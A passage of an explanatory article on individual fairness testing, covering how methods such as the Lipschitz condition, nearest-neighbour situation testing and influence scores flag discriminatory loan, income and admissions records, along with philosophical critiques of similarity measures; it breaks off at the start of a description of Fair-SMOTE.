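# Finding discriminatory training records and model inputs with individual fairness tests

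## What it means to call one record or one input discriminatory

Banks, courts, employers and universities keep records of their decisions about people, and many now train statistical models on these records to help make new decisions. If loan officers once treated women or black applicants worse than others, the records preserve that treatment, and a model trained on them can repeat it. Researchers usually measure the problem in aggregate, by comparing approval rates or error rates between groups. A smaller body of work checks the records in a dataset, or the inputs to a model, one at a time and flags those that show discrimination. Most of these methods start from individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment, but they test for it in different ways and can give different results for the same person.

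### A loan table with seven rows

*Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy* (Verma, Ernst and Just, 2021) uses an invented set of past loan decisions small enough to check by eye. Each row, or record, gives one applicant's income and wealth, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the applicant's race, and a label, which here is the bank's decision. Race is the protected attribute, meaning that law or policy restricts unequal treatment based on it.

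| Record | Income | Wealth | Race | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | White | Approved |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Black | Refused |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | White | Approved |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Black | Refused |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | White | Refused |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Black | Refused |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Black | Approved |

Verma and colleagues call record 2 a biased decision because the bank refused a black applicant with a high income and approved every white applicant with a high income. Applicant 2 also had more income and more wealth than applicant 3, so no rule that rewards both could approve 3 and refuse 2. But the bank approved applicant 7, who is also black, and the table doesn't include debts or missed payments, either of which might explain the refusal.

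Now suppose the bank trains a model on the seven rows to predict the decision for new applicants. To find out whether race affects the predictions, Verma and colleagues generated 700 pairs of artificial applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same income and wealth but differed in race. In 181 pairs, or 26%, the model approved one applicant and refused the other. The researchers then ranked the seven training records by influence, an estimate of how much removing or altering a record would change a model's predictions. Record 2 ranked first and record 7 second.

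### Unfair labels, unfair predictions and their causes

The exercise flagged three kinds of records and inputs. The first is a training record whose label looks unfair, and only record 2 in this table qualifies. The second is an input for which the trained model's predictions are unfair. The exercise found 181 pairs of these inputs, none of which appears in the table or describes a real applicant. The third is a training record that causes unfair predictions on other inputs, which the influence ranking is meant to find.

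In record 7, the bank gave a loan to a rich black applicant. Nobody would call that decision unfair to the applicant, yet the record ranks second for influence on the unfair predictions. When Verma and colleagues deleted record 2 and retrained the model, the number of discriminatory pairs fell from 181 to one. When they deleted record 7 as well, the share of discriminatory pairs went back up to 16%, probably because the only black applicants left were 4 and 6, both refused, which made race a useful predictor of refusal. Their procedure keeps record 7 because it stops deleting as soon as a deletion fails to help. But they also hypothesize that the ranking runs from the most to the least biased record, and that does not hold for the second record in their own example.

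A model can be trained on discriminatory records and still have no inputs that a test flags as discriminatory. If the model never receives race as an input, changing an applicant's race cannot change its output, so a test that changes only race will flag nothing, however many unfair refusals the training data contain. The model can still reproduce those refusals through a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute without naming it. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, cite the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. The software did not consider race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was included.

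A model can also learn to discriminate from records whose labels are all justified. Verma and colleagues distinguish label bias, where human prejudice has affected the labels, from selection bias, where the choice of records creates a link between group and label. A bank might refuse each of fifty black applicants for good reasons and then, by accident, train its model on those fifty and few other black applicants. Each label would be justified, but the model could still learn to reject applicants because they are black. Verma and colleagues therefore delete suspicious records instead of correcting their labels, because the label may not be the problem.

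A record can also be harmful without being faulty. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) examined a model that misclassified a handwritten 4 as a 2. Of the ten training images with the most influence on that error, six pushed the model towards it, and these were 2s that looked like the misclassified 4.

When a model treats two matched applicants differently, the difference alone does not show whether one was wrongly denied a loan or the other was wrongly given one. As a rule of thumb, Verma and colleagues assume that the model treated unfairly the applicant about whom it was less confident. Scores for training records can be ambiguous in the same way. In *AIM*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) count a record as biased when comparable people in the other group received a different result, provided that result was not due to chance. Their example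 is a woman who was refused a loan that a similar man received. However, the formula is symmetrical, so a man who was approved also scores high if the bank consistently refused similar women. A list of flagged records can therefore include people who benefited from discrimination as well as people who were harmed by it.

Some of the artificial inputs that a test flags may not resemble any input the software will receive in use. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a bank may care only about applications like those its customers send in, and not about every combination of values that a form allows. But testing only realistic applications can miss discrimination that the software is capable of and that testing every combination would find.

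### Decisions and outcomes

Each label in the loan table is a decision label, which records what someone at the bank decided about the applicant. That person could have decided differently. Other datasets have outcome labels, which record what happened to the person, such as whether a borrower repaid. An outcome label may not be anyone's choice, so a flag on a record with one can mean something different.

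Fairness research relies heavily on a few datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed fairness articles from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021 and found 118 uses of the Adult dataset, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit.

- **Adult** holds answers to the US Current Population Survey of March 1994, including each respondent's age, sex, race, education and occupation. Its label is whether the person's income was above $50,000.
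- **COMPAS** describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-assessment tool of that name scored in 2013 and 2014. Its label is whether the authorities booked the defendant into jail for a new offence committed within two years of the scoring.
- **German Credit** describes people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Its label is whether the borrower paid every instalment on time.

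None of the three labels is a decision to grant or refuse something. A woman in Adult may be labelled "below $50,000" while most men with her education and occupation are labelled above it. An employer may have underpaid her, but the dataset identifies no employer, and the men she resembles presumably worked for many different ones. The label is also sensitive to small differences in reported income, since people on $49,000 and $51,000 get opposite labels. Fabris and colleagues note that survey respondents tend to under-report their income and that fairness results on Adult shift a good deal with the choice of threshold. A flag in Adult may well reflect discrimination somewhere in the labour market, but it can't be attributed to an identifiable decision-maker.

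German Credit is more limited. The corrected edition of the data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), defines the label as whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. The file contains no applicants whom the bank turned away, so no method can find an unfair refusal in it. Fabris and colleagues describe a worse defect for anyone who studies sex discrimination: single men share a code with women who are married, separated or divorced, so the borrower's sex cannot be recovered. Many researchers have still used sex as a protected attribute in this dataset, but a flag that depends on comparing its "men" with its "women" has little value.

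The labels in COMPAS fall between outcomes and human decisions. Reoffending is an outcome, but the dataset records re-arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. A suspicious label may therefore reflect decisions by the police rather than by the court or the makers of the risk tool.

Researchers know about these faults but mostly still use the datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists the same three as the most used, with 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) offer 44 documented tabular datasets as alternatives. Until researchers widely adopt such alternatives, much of the evidence about methods for finding unfair decisions will come from data that doesn't record any decisions.

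### Equal rates, unequal treatment

Group fairness requires a statistic, such as the approval rate, to be equal across groups. It is easier to check than individual fairness because it doesn't require deciding which people are alike, but it can miss a lot of discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that approves a random 30% of its purple applicants and the 30% of its green applicants with the most savings. Suppose there are 100 applicants of each colour, with the same spread of savings in both groups, so that every purple applicant has a green counterpart with equal savings. On average, the results are as follows.

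| | Purple approved | Green approved | Matched pairs with different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 biggest savers | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 21 |
| Other 70 | 21 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 21 |
| All | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 42 |

The approval rates are identical, so the bank gets a perfect score on a group measure. Yet in 42 of 100 matched pairs, one person gets a loan and the other does not. Half of these differences favour the green applicant and half favour the purple one, so they cancel out in the average.

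Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) give less artificial cases in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In one, a firm under audit interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy the auditors but takes little care to invite the strongest, who could compete for the job. The best minority candidates can then lose their chance at the job even though interview rates match across groups.

Individual fairness can miss large disparities between groups, as Dwork and colleagues also describe. Suppose a minority makes up 100 of 1,000 people. 90 people in the minority and 90 in the majority have low credit scores, and everyone else has a high one. A lender shows its better offer only to people with high scores. Everyone receives the same treatment as the people most like them, so a search for single unfair cases finds nothing. But 90% of the majority see the better offer, compared with 10% of the minority.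 A hostile lender could go further and replace the poorer offer with a message meant to drive customers away. It would then lose most of its minority customers and keep most of the others.

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, disputes the view in many technical papers that individual and group fairness are rivals. Binns describes an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man then loses his interview and points to women with very similar qualifications who kept theirs. Binns argues that whether he has a grievance depends on what the selection is for and where the original gap came from, and that these questions arise under either measure. Binns adds that a model which satisfies individual fairness still generalises across everybody with the same recorded features, so it also treats people as members of a class. The same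 limitation applies to methods that flag records or inputs by comparing individuals, because they compare rows, and two people with identical rows may differ in ways that no column records.

### From law to training data

According to *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), psychometricians began to examine the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s, and work on machine learning and software followed from about 2008. The early papers relied on group measures. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) took situation testing from legal practice into data mining. Its method flagged a record when the record's nearest neighbours inside the protected group had fared significantly differently from its nearest neighbours outside the group. Dwork and colleagues formally defined individual fairness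 in a paper they first circulated in April 2011 and published in 2012. Their definition limits how differently a model may treat two people according to how alike they are.

Automated testing of software for discrimination dates from 2017, when Galhotra and colleagues released a tool called Themis. They ran it on 20 systems, 12 of them from earlier work that had tried to avoid discrimination, and found that even such systems could discriminate across up to 98% of some part of the input range. The idea spread quickly, and Chen and colleagues date 89% of publications on fairness testing to 2019 or later.

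Methods for scoring training records date from the 2020s. After work by Verma and colleagues in 2021, *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) ranked training examples by their influence on fairness to pick out suspicious ones. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) dropped selected records to improve group fairness measures, so a record chosen this way need not involve unequal treatment of similar people. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) considered the effect of changing one of a record's attributes as well as the effect of removing the record.

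Work on the older methods has also continued. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) revises the 2011 method using causal models, and *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) extends the search for unfair inputs from pairs to whole clusters. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the 9s in a set of handwritten digits as 4s. Using influence scores, they flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the true ones. However, they chose the 9s at random, whereas a prejudiced loan officer's refusals are not random.

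## Similar people, similar treatment, and who decides what counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues turned the principle of similar treatment into an inequality that either holds or fails for any two people. It compares two distances. One is the distance between the people, which comes from a similarity measure and is small when they are alike for the decision at hand. The other is the distance between the model's outputs for them. A model satisfies the condition if, for every two people x and y,

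D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the model's output for x, D is the distance between two outputs, d is the similarity measure and L is a constant. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The original version omits L, which is equivalent to setting L = 1, but later authors often include it, as Zhao and Ng do in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026).

Suppose the distance between two loan applicants is 0.1 and L is 1. A model gives one a 0.62 chance of approval and the other a 0.45 chance. The gap is 0.17 and the condition allows only 0.1, so the pair violates it. If L were 2, the condition would allow 0.2 and the pair would pass.

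In this example, D is the difference between the two chances. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version based on ratios, which is stricter about rare outcomes. If a model gives two people a 1% and a 2% chance of a loan, the difference is only 0.01, but the second person's chance is twice the first's. Under the ratio version, the distance is the natural logarithm of two, or about 0.69.

The inequality does not refer to sex, race or any other protected attribute, so a violating pair may be two white men of the same age. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) uses a common definition of discrimination, on which people are worse off because they belong to a socially salient group. By that definition, a violation shows that the model is inconsistent, but showing that it discriminates takes further evidence.

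### Looser versions

Zhao and Ng consider requiring every pair to pass too strict, because a few awkward comparisons can force large changes to a model and make it less accurate. Researchers have loosened the condition in several ways. The local version checks only pairs within a set radius of each other. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds a small fixed allowance to the permitted gap. A threshold version, which Räz credits to Friedler and colleagues, drops the proportionality and requires any two people closer than one cut-off to have outputs closer than a second cut-off.

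The table applies all of these to three invented pairs, with L set at 1.

| Version | Pair A: distance 0.10, gap 0.17 | Pair B: distance 0.02, gap 0.05 | Pair C: distance 0.30, gap 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Local, radius 0.05 | Not compared | Violation | Not compared |
| Allowance of 0.10 | Passes | Passes | Violation |
| Threshold: within 0.15, gap at most 0.15 | Violation | Passes | Not compared |

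Each of the looser versions finds one violation, different for each version. The settings matter as much as the version. Zhao and Ng point out that a very small radius leaves some people with no one to compare them to, while a large one links people who are not meaningfully alike.

They also note that a violation identifies a pair of people, so it doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. If the applicant with the lower chance in pair A also formed violating pairs with thirty other people, that would be a reason to suspect the lower score, but the inequality doesn't count violations. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this problem by comparing each person with an average.

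### Cut-offs

The condition works badly for yes/no decisions. If a bank approves one applicant and refuses another, the distance between the outputs is 1, the largest possible. When L is 1, the condition permits this only if the applicants are also at least 1 apart.

If 101 applicants are lined up by credit score, each at a distance of 0.01 from the next, and the bank refuses the first and approves the last, then at least one refused applicant is next to an approved one. That pair violates the condition. Moving the cut-off only moves the violation to a different pair. A more complicated rule doesn't help, because any rule that refuses some of these applicants and approves others must treat two neighbours differently. Setting L at 100 would remove the violation, but the condition would then allow the bank to treat any two of the 101 applicants in any way.

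In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) cites Johnson and Jordan's similar point about law. A strict requirement to treat like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age, since someone a day too young is almost exactly like someone just old enough.

Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model output probabilities. The first applicant in the line could have no chance of a loan, the next a chance of 0.01, and so on up to certainty for the last. Neighbours' chances differ by 0.01, so every pair passes. But the bank has to draw lots, which can still give nearly identical people different results. If two applicants have chances of 0.62 and 0.60 and the bank draws separately for each, their results will differ about 48% of the time. Lecture slides from Duke University (2018) describe such a model as fair only before the draw.

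A bank that doesn't want to run a lottery can approve everyone whose probability is above 0.5, but this brings the cut-off back. Two applicants with probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495 and a distance of 0.02 pass a test that compares probabilities but fail one that compares decisions. Räz warns that applying a threshold to a fair score may produce an unfair rule. Dwork and colleagues prove that later processing preserves their guarantee, but their proof covers steps that act on the outcome of the draw, not a threshold that replaces the draw.

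This limits what the condition can reveal about training records. A decision label is either yes or no, so testing the labels directly will find violations around any cut-off, even one the bank applied identically to everyone. The condition is better suited to a model's scores.

### Where similarity measures come from

Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose the similarity measure, or a civil rights organisation would propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They call finding and justifying a measure among the most challenging parts of their approach. Some institutions already use something close to a similarity measure, such as a credit score or a formula that combines grades and test results. Another option is to ask a panel of experts how far apart various pairs of people are. Experts are expensive, so the paper considers how few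 questions are needed to approximate the whole measure. Dwork and colleagues think machine learning can supply distances between people in the same group, but that comparisons across groups, which are the ones that matter for finding discrimination, may need human insight.

Later researchers have tried to learn the similarity measure. Fleisher describes work by Ilvento, who builds one from people's judgements about who is relevantly similar, and by Mukherjee and colleagues, who can use hand-picked groups of similar examples. Binns describes methods that cluster people by their recorded features, without human judges. According to the Duke slides, an accurate measure may be harder to learn than a good model.

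The simplest approach is to compute distances from the columns of the dataset. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) does this for a small table of job applicants and marks each pair whose outputs differ by more than their distance. One component of the distance is the difference in two applicants' job experience, divided by the largest such difference in the dataset, so the result for one pair depends on the other applicants. Suppose experience is the only feature, two applicants are two years apart, and the largest difference in the dataset is ten years. Their distance is 0.2, so a gap of 0.1 in their scores passes. If a new applicant increases the largest difference to forty years, their distance falls to 0.05, and the same 0.1 gap becomes a violation.

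Other choices about similarity are openly moral. Binns imagines a college that concludes that adversity costs applicants from group A an average of 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. The college can then treat a group A applicant with 1500 as equal to a group B applicant with 1600. If 100 points count as a distance of 0.2, the chances of admission for two applicants 100 points apart may differ by up to 20 percentage points. A model that gives everyone with 1500 a 50% chance and everyone with 1600 a 70% chance passes on raw scores. It fails on adjusted scores because the group A applicant with 1500 has a lower chance than the group B applicant with 1600, who now counts as equal. A second model raises the group A applicant's chance to 70%. It passes on adjusted scores but fails on raw ones, because a group B applicant with the same score of 1500 still has only a 50% chance.

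Loan data raise the same problem. In another of Binns's examples, bank clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. A man and a woman with identical repayment records may therefore not have been equally reliable, and a measure that relies on the records alone will miss the difference.

According to the Duke slides, someone with complete freedom to choose the measure can make any model pass. They only have to define the distance between two people as the gap between the model's outputs for them.

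### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness and should not be the only check on a model. In one of Fleisher's arguments, software advises a college to reject every applicant. Everyone gets the same output, so no pair can violate the condition. But applicants who would have done well at the college have been treated unfairly, and a definition of fairness that an unfair rule can satisfy must be wrong. Similarly, a risk tool that satisfies the condition would still satisfy it, but be unfair, if its makers raised everybody's risk score by the same large amount for no reason.

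One reply is that these cases are unjust, or wrong in some other way, but not unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would want to correct a rejected applicant who called the decision unfair. Räz adds that universal rejection need not be discrimination, since it doesn't single out a group, and that it would do serious harm to an institution with places to fill. In any case, the argument shows only that unfair models can pass, which is no reason to dismiss a violation. Fleisher accepts that clear violations are evidence of unfairness.

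Fleisher argues that a similarity measure learned from human judges can hide violations. Asking many judges helps cancel out random mistakes, but averaging preserves a bias that most of them share. If most judges underestimate how similar black applicants are to equally qualified white applicants, the learned distances between the two groups will be too large, and the individual fairness condition will excuse unequal treatment that it should have caught. Fleisher suggests also checking group fairness measures, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the aggregate.

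Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, extends the worry to similarity measures that an algorithm learns from data. That algorithm also makes predictions, so it should presumably be fair too. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another similarity measure, and so on. If it is tested in some other way, it's unclear why that test isn't good enough for the original model. Eva adds that several equally accurate models may rely on different features and so produce very different similarity measures, with no principled way to choose among them. Publishing the measure, as Dwork and colleagues proposed, would at least let outsiders inspect the distances and object to particular ones. This is easier with a points formula than with a measure learned by a complex model.

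Fleisher's third argument compares two universities. One trains a model on its past admissions, which favoured white applicants, and the model's predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other uses affirmative action, and its model learns to admit more black applicants. For each model, someone could construct a similarity measure that takes race into account and under which the model satisfies the inequality. Yet the two cases are morally very different. That difference must come from a judgement about when it is fair to take race into account, which someone has to make before computing any distances. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike.

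A defender can concede this and still find the condition useful. Once people have agreed on what matters, the similarity measure records their judgements in one place and the inequality applies them to every pair. Fleisher finds this reply promising, although it gives up the claim that the condition defines fairness. It also means that a violation shows the model treated two people inconsistently, provided the measure includes everything that ought to count.

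The last argument is that a suitable measure doesn't always exist. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget and Claire. They have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT, but Bridget has done charity work and Claire has won science competitions. The committee then learns that Claire retook the test and scored 1320, but it still can't decide. Alice is the ideal applicant, so an applicant's distance from her shows how good that applicant is.

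1. The committee couldn't choose at first, so Bridget and Claire with 1300 are equally far from Alice.
2. The extra points didn't settle it, so Bridget and Claire with 1320 are also equally far from Alice.
3. Claire is a better applicant with 1320 than with 1300, so the higher score must bring Claire closer to Alice.

The first two statements make Claire's distance the same before and after the retake, which contradicts the third. Fleisher concludes that an accurate measure is impossible where values such as achievement and community service have no common scale. A partial ranking of who is more similar to whom could replace the distances, but it would not show how large the differences are.

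The practical harm may be smaller than the logic suggests. The condition limits how differently a model may treat people but never requires it to treat them differently. A college could set Claire's distance from Alice at 0.20 before the retake and 0.19 after it, and still give Bridget and both versions of Claire the same chance. The distances would not reflect the committee's values, as Fleisher says, but the committee could still make the right decision in this case.

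### Unfair models that pass

Räz goes further than the example of rejecting everyone and proves that someone can target a particular group without breaking the condition. They can start with a model that passes and change its scores without widening the gap between any two people, which guarantees that the new model also passes.

Suppose two groups each have 100 job applicants, 20 of whom score above 0.5. In group A, another 60 score exactly 0.5 and the remaining 20 score below 0.4. In group B, 20 score exactly 0.5 and 60 score below 0.4. The employer lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5, inclusive, to 0.4 and subtracts 0.1 from every score above 0.5. No gap between any two applicants' scores has grown, but group A's average has fallen by 0.08 and group B's by only 0.04. Räz notes that such a change could also happen innocently, for instance when someone sorts scores into risk bands.

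A second kind of change reverses the order of some applicants. The employer leaves scores up to 0.5 alone, subtracts each score between 0.5 and 0.6 from 1, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4, and takes 0.2 off every higher score. An applicant who used to score 0.6 now ranks below one who scored 0.5. Again, no gap between two applicants' scores has grown, so the model passes.

The condition doesn't catch this because it depends only on the size of a difference, not its direction. In the seven-row loan table, applicant 2, who is black, had more income and more wealth than applicant 3, who is white. If the similarity measure is the average difference in income and wealth, the distance between them is 0.25. A model could give applicant 2 a chance of approval 0.25 lower than applicant 3's and still pass. If applicant 2 had been even richer, the distance would have been larger and the condition would have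 allowed worse treatment.

These manipulations work only if the groups' scores are distributed differently, and they usually hurt some people outside the targeted group. Checking average scores by group would expose the first example. Räz recommends combining the condition with group measures and, where it matters, also requiring the model to keep people in the right order.

Räz also shows that a very detailed similarity measure can make the condition empty. Suppose the data contain something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, and the measure puts any two people who differ at all at a distance of 1. Outputs can't differ by more than 1, so every model passes. At the other extreme, a measure that puts everyone at a distance of 0 allows only models that give everyone the same output. Räz uses the first case against Binns, who held that individual fairness always generalises across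 people with the same features. If no two people share their features, there is nothing to generalise across. But then there is also nobody to compare a person with, so there is no way to find an unfair decision.

### Individual and group measures together

Binns, writing before Fleisher and Räz, partly answers both. On Binns's account, group measures also depend on the moral assumptions that Fleisher finds hidden in the similarity measure. Someone who believes that a gap in test scores reflects personal choices can compare individuals on raw scores. The matching group measure is equal calibration: of the people a model gives a 70% chance of graduating, about 70% should graduate in each group. Someone who blames unjust social structures can compare individuals on adjusted scores or, at the group level, require equal admission rates. The conflict is between two beliefs about where the gap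 came from, and each belief can be expressed as an individual or a group measure. So if a pair violates the condition on raw scores but passes on adjusted ones, more computation on the same data won't settle which result is right.

Eva proposes replacing individual fairness with base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference in how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group. This needs no measure of similarity between individuals. Eva argues that, along with other group measures, it detects the kinds of unfairness that worried Dwork and colleagues at least as well as individual fairness does.

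Base rate tracking is a serious proposal for judging a whole model, but it doesn't help find individual cases. Eva concedes that if a model swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of the same group, the group's average stays the same and base rate tracking doesn't detect the swap, but replies that other group measures, such as error rates, would detect many such swaps. A single swap among thousands of people would hardly change those measures either, and no group average can identify the person who lost out.

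### Evidence that others can check

In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that every notion of individual fairness should rest on comparisons, and that any failure to be fair should give rise to finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition meets this requirement because the model's outputs for two people and the distance between those people are enough to prove a violation. Anyone with those figures can repeat the calculation.

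Proving that a model has no violations is much harder than finding one. A dataset of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, and the model will also score people who aren't in it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* notes that sampling cannot guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

If Ben-David and colleagues are right, a method that flags a person should also name the comparators and show how the model treated them. They want evidence of harm to remain available to individuals so that they can seek redress, and a suspicion score alone gives a person nothing to take to the bank or to a court. They also want unfairness to have a direction, for example through a ranking of the possible decisions. Approval is better than refusal, so in the pair with chances of 0.62 and 0.45, the second applicant may have been harmed. That applicant could show the bank both chances and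 the distance of 0.1. The bank could check the chances against its own model, but it could still argue that the two applicants were not that similar.

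## Comparing a record with similar people in the other group

In situation testing, investigators have two testers with matched qualifications, for instance a man and a woman, apply for the same job or loan, and compare how the employer or bank treats them. Using matched testers lets investigators avoid the argument that the two applicants were not really alike. *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques* (Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran, 2025) reports that US studies of this kind found discriminatory behaviour by roughly 20% to 40% of employers. In court, evidence that an employer treated the testers differently can shift the burden of proof to the employer, who then has to give a legitimate reason for the difference.

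A woman whom a bank refused last year can't go back and apply as a man, but the bank's records may contain men and other women who resembled her, and a computer can find them. Ruggieri and Turini published this version of situation testing in 2011 with a co-author whom some later papers cite as Luong and others as Thanh.

### Fifteen women and fifteen men

The method starts with a person in the protected group, such as a woman who didn't get a loan, and measures her distance from every other applicant. For a number such as income, it divides the difference between two people by the largest difference in the dataset. For a category such as occupation, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The overall distance is the average across all features except sex.

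The method then picks the k women and the k men nearest to her, where the analyst chooses k. It calculates the share of refusals in each set, subtracts the men's share from the women's, and flags her record if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Suppose k is 15 and the bank refused 9 of the 15 women and 2 of the 15 men. The refusal rates are 0.60 and 0.13, and the difference is 0.47. With so few people, some of that could be luck, so *Counterfactual Situation Testing* adds a one-sided confidence interval. Its lower bound at the 95% level is

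(p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k]

where p₁ and p₂ are the women's and the men's refusal rates. Here the square root is 0.154, so the margin is 0.25 and the lower bound is 0.21. That is well above zero, and the difference is statistically significant.

If the bank had refused 6 of the men, the difference would have been 0.20 and the lower bound −0.09, so chance could explain the difference. With the same refusal rates among 50 women and 50 men, the lower bound would be 0.04 and the difference would be significant. But a larger k also brings in people who are less like her. Legal situation testing without algorithms often uses 30 comparisons.

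The formula fails at the extremes. If the bank refused all 15 women and none of the 15 men, the margin is zero, even though 30 people are too few to give certainty. Exact methods for small samples avoid this. An analyst who checks thousands of people should also expect some false flags, because at the 95% level about one comparison in twenty can look significant by chance. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* corrects for testing several protected attributes on the same person, but not for testing many people.

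Ruggieri and Turini trained a second model on the flagged and unflagged records to describe which kinds of people had suffered discrimination. They also changed the decision labels of flagged records before training a new model on the data. Changing the labels requires stronger assumptions than deleting the records, because it assumes that the flag is right and that the opposite decision was correct.

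### Flags without unequal treatment

An experiment in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* gives a reason for caution about these comparisons. The researchers generated 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, and lowered the women's salaries and bank balances to imitate the effects of past disadvantage. The bank's rule ignored sex and approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance came to more than $225,000. Situation testing with nearest neighbours flagged 55 women when k was 15 and 204 when k was 250.

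The bank never refused a woman a loan that it would have given to a man with the same salary and balance. The flags seem to come from imperfect matches. Under the bank's formula, the average salary and balance of the 55 flagged women's female neighbours come to about $224,800, just below the cut-off, while those of their male neighbours come to about $227,900, just above it. Setting k to 250 brought in more distant neighbours, which probably made the mismatch worse. The confidence interval allows for chance but not for poor matches, and 44 of the 55 flags were still statistically significant.

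The bank's rule may still be unfair, since it penalises women for a disadvantage that has already reduced their salaries. Nearest-neighbour situation testing doesn't test for that kind of unfairness, but *Counterfactual Situation Testing* does. It uses a causal model to estimate what the woman's record would have been had she been a man, then replaces her male neighbours with the male neighbours of that counterfactual record.

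Even a well-matched comparison is only prima facie evidence of discrimination, meaning it is enough to require an answer from the bank. The bank can then give its reason for the decision, and the applicant still has to make a case in court.

### Which features count

In the loan experiment, only two features affected the decision, and the method used both. Real datasets may have dozens of features, many of them irrelevant, and the original distance weights them all equally.

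*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) gives an example of this problem. A black applicant who has defaulted in the past asks for a loan of between 20,000 and 30,000. One white applicant wants the same amount but has never defaulted. Another has defaulted but wants a smaller loan. The original distance puts both equally close to the black applicant, although past defaults should matter much more to a lender than a modest difference in the amount. Whoever defines the distance also has to decide whether to include postcodes, which may be informative about a person's finances but can be a proxy for race.

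*Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) uses a causal network, a diagram of which features affect which others, to choose the similar records. It gives more weight to features with a larger causal effect on the decision and ignores those with no direct effect. Lenders objects that experts may not have a reliable network, and that networks learned from data are often unstable. Adding or removing one link can change which people count as similar.

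Lenders instead learns the weights from the labels, using a method first published with Toon Calders in 2021. The algorithm looks for weights that put people with the same label close together and people with different labels far apart, but it only compares people of the same sex. Height, for example, may predict wages in the whole dataset because men are taller and earn more. If height doesn't predict wages within either sex, it gets a weight of zero. Lenders proves this for any feature that is related to the label only through the protected attribute.

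In tests on the Adult income data, the learned distance made different trade-offs from the original one. For example, one person had a capital gain of 5,455. Under the original distance, the person's ten nearest neighbours all had the same marital status as the person, but their capital gains averaged only 1,956. Under the learned distance, the average was 5,092, but only three neighbours shared the person's marital status. The learned matches are better if capital gains matter more to income than marital status does, which is what the algorithm learned from the labels.

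But the labels only show what mattered in the past. If loan officers favoured people with expensive addresses, among both black and white applicants, the algorithm will learn that address is important. It will then compare a refused applicant with people from similar addresses and may miss the unfairness.

Lenders also drops the female neighbours and looks only at how the bank treated similar men, because a woman can suffer discrimination even if other women don't. Lenders acknowledges that this makes false flags more likely. Suppose an employer makes offers to 80% of a group of equally capable men and women, regardless of sex. If a woman is refused, 80% of the men like her will have got an offer, so the method may flag her. The original version would compare the refusal rates for similar men and women, which are both 20%, and find no difference.

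To reduce false flags, Lenders calculates the same score for men who were turned down and sets the threshold near the top of their range, ignoring outliers. In the example, rejected men would also score about 0.8, so a woman would need a higher score to be flagged. Lenders also uses men's records to set k, trying 10, 20, 30 and 40 neighbours and keeping the number that best predicts men's results from those of similar men. Both steps assume that the data contain no discrimination against men.

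Lenders concludes that a human auditor should decide whether the neighbours are similar enough to support a judgement. A later system in the same work applies this by withholding some of a model's predictions when situation testing suggests they are unfair. A person then reviews each case along with an explanation of why it was flagged.

### Deleting records with Fair-SMOTE

*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) also uses the term "situation testing", but to mean something different. Its method, Fair-SMOTE, cleans training data. It builds on SMOTE, an older technique that adds synthetic records to a dataset when one label is rare.

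1. Divide the training records into four subgroups by label and protected attribute, such as women with high incomes.
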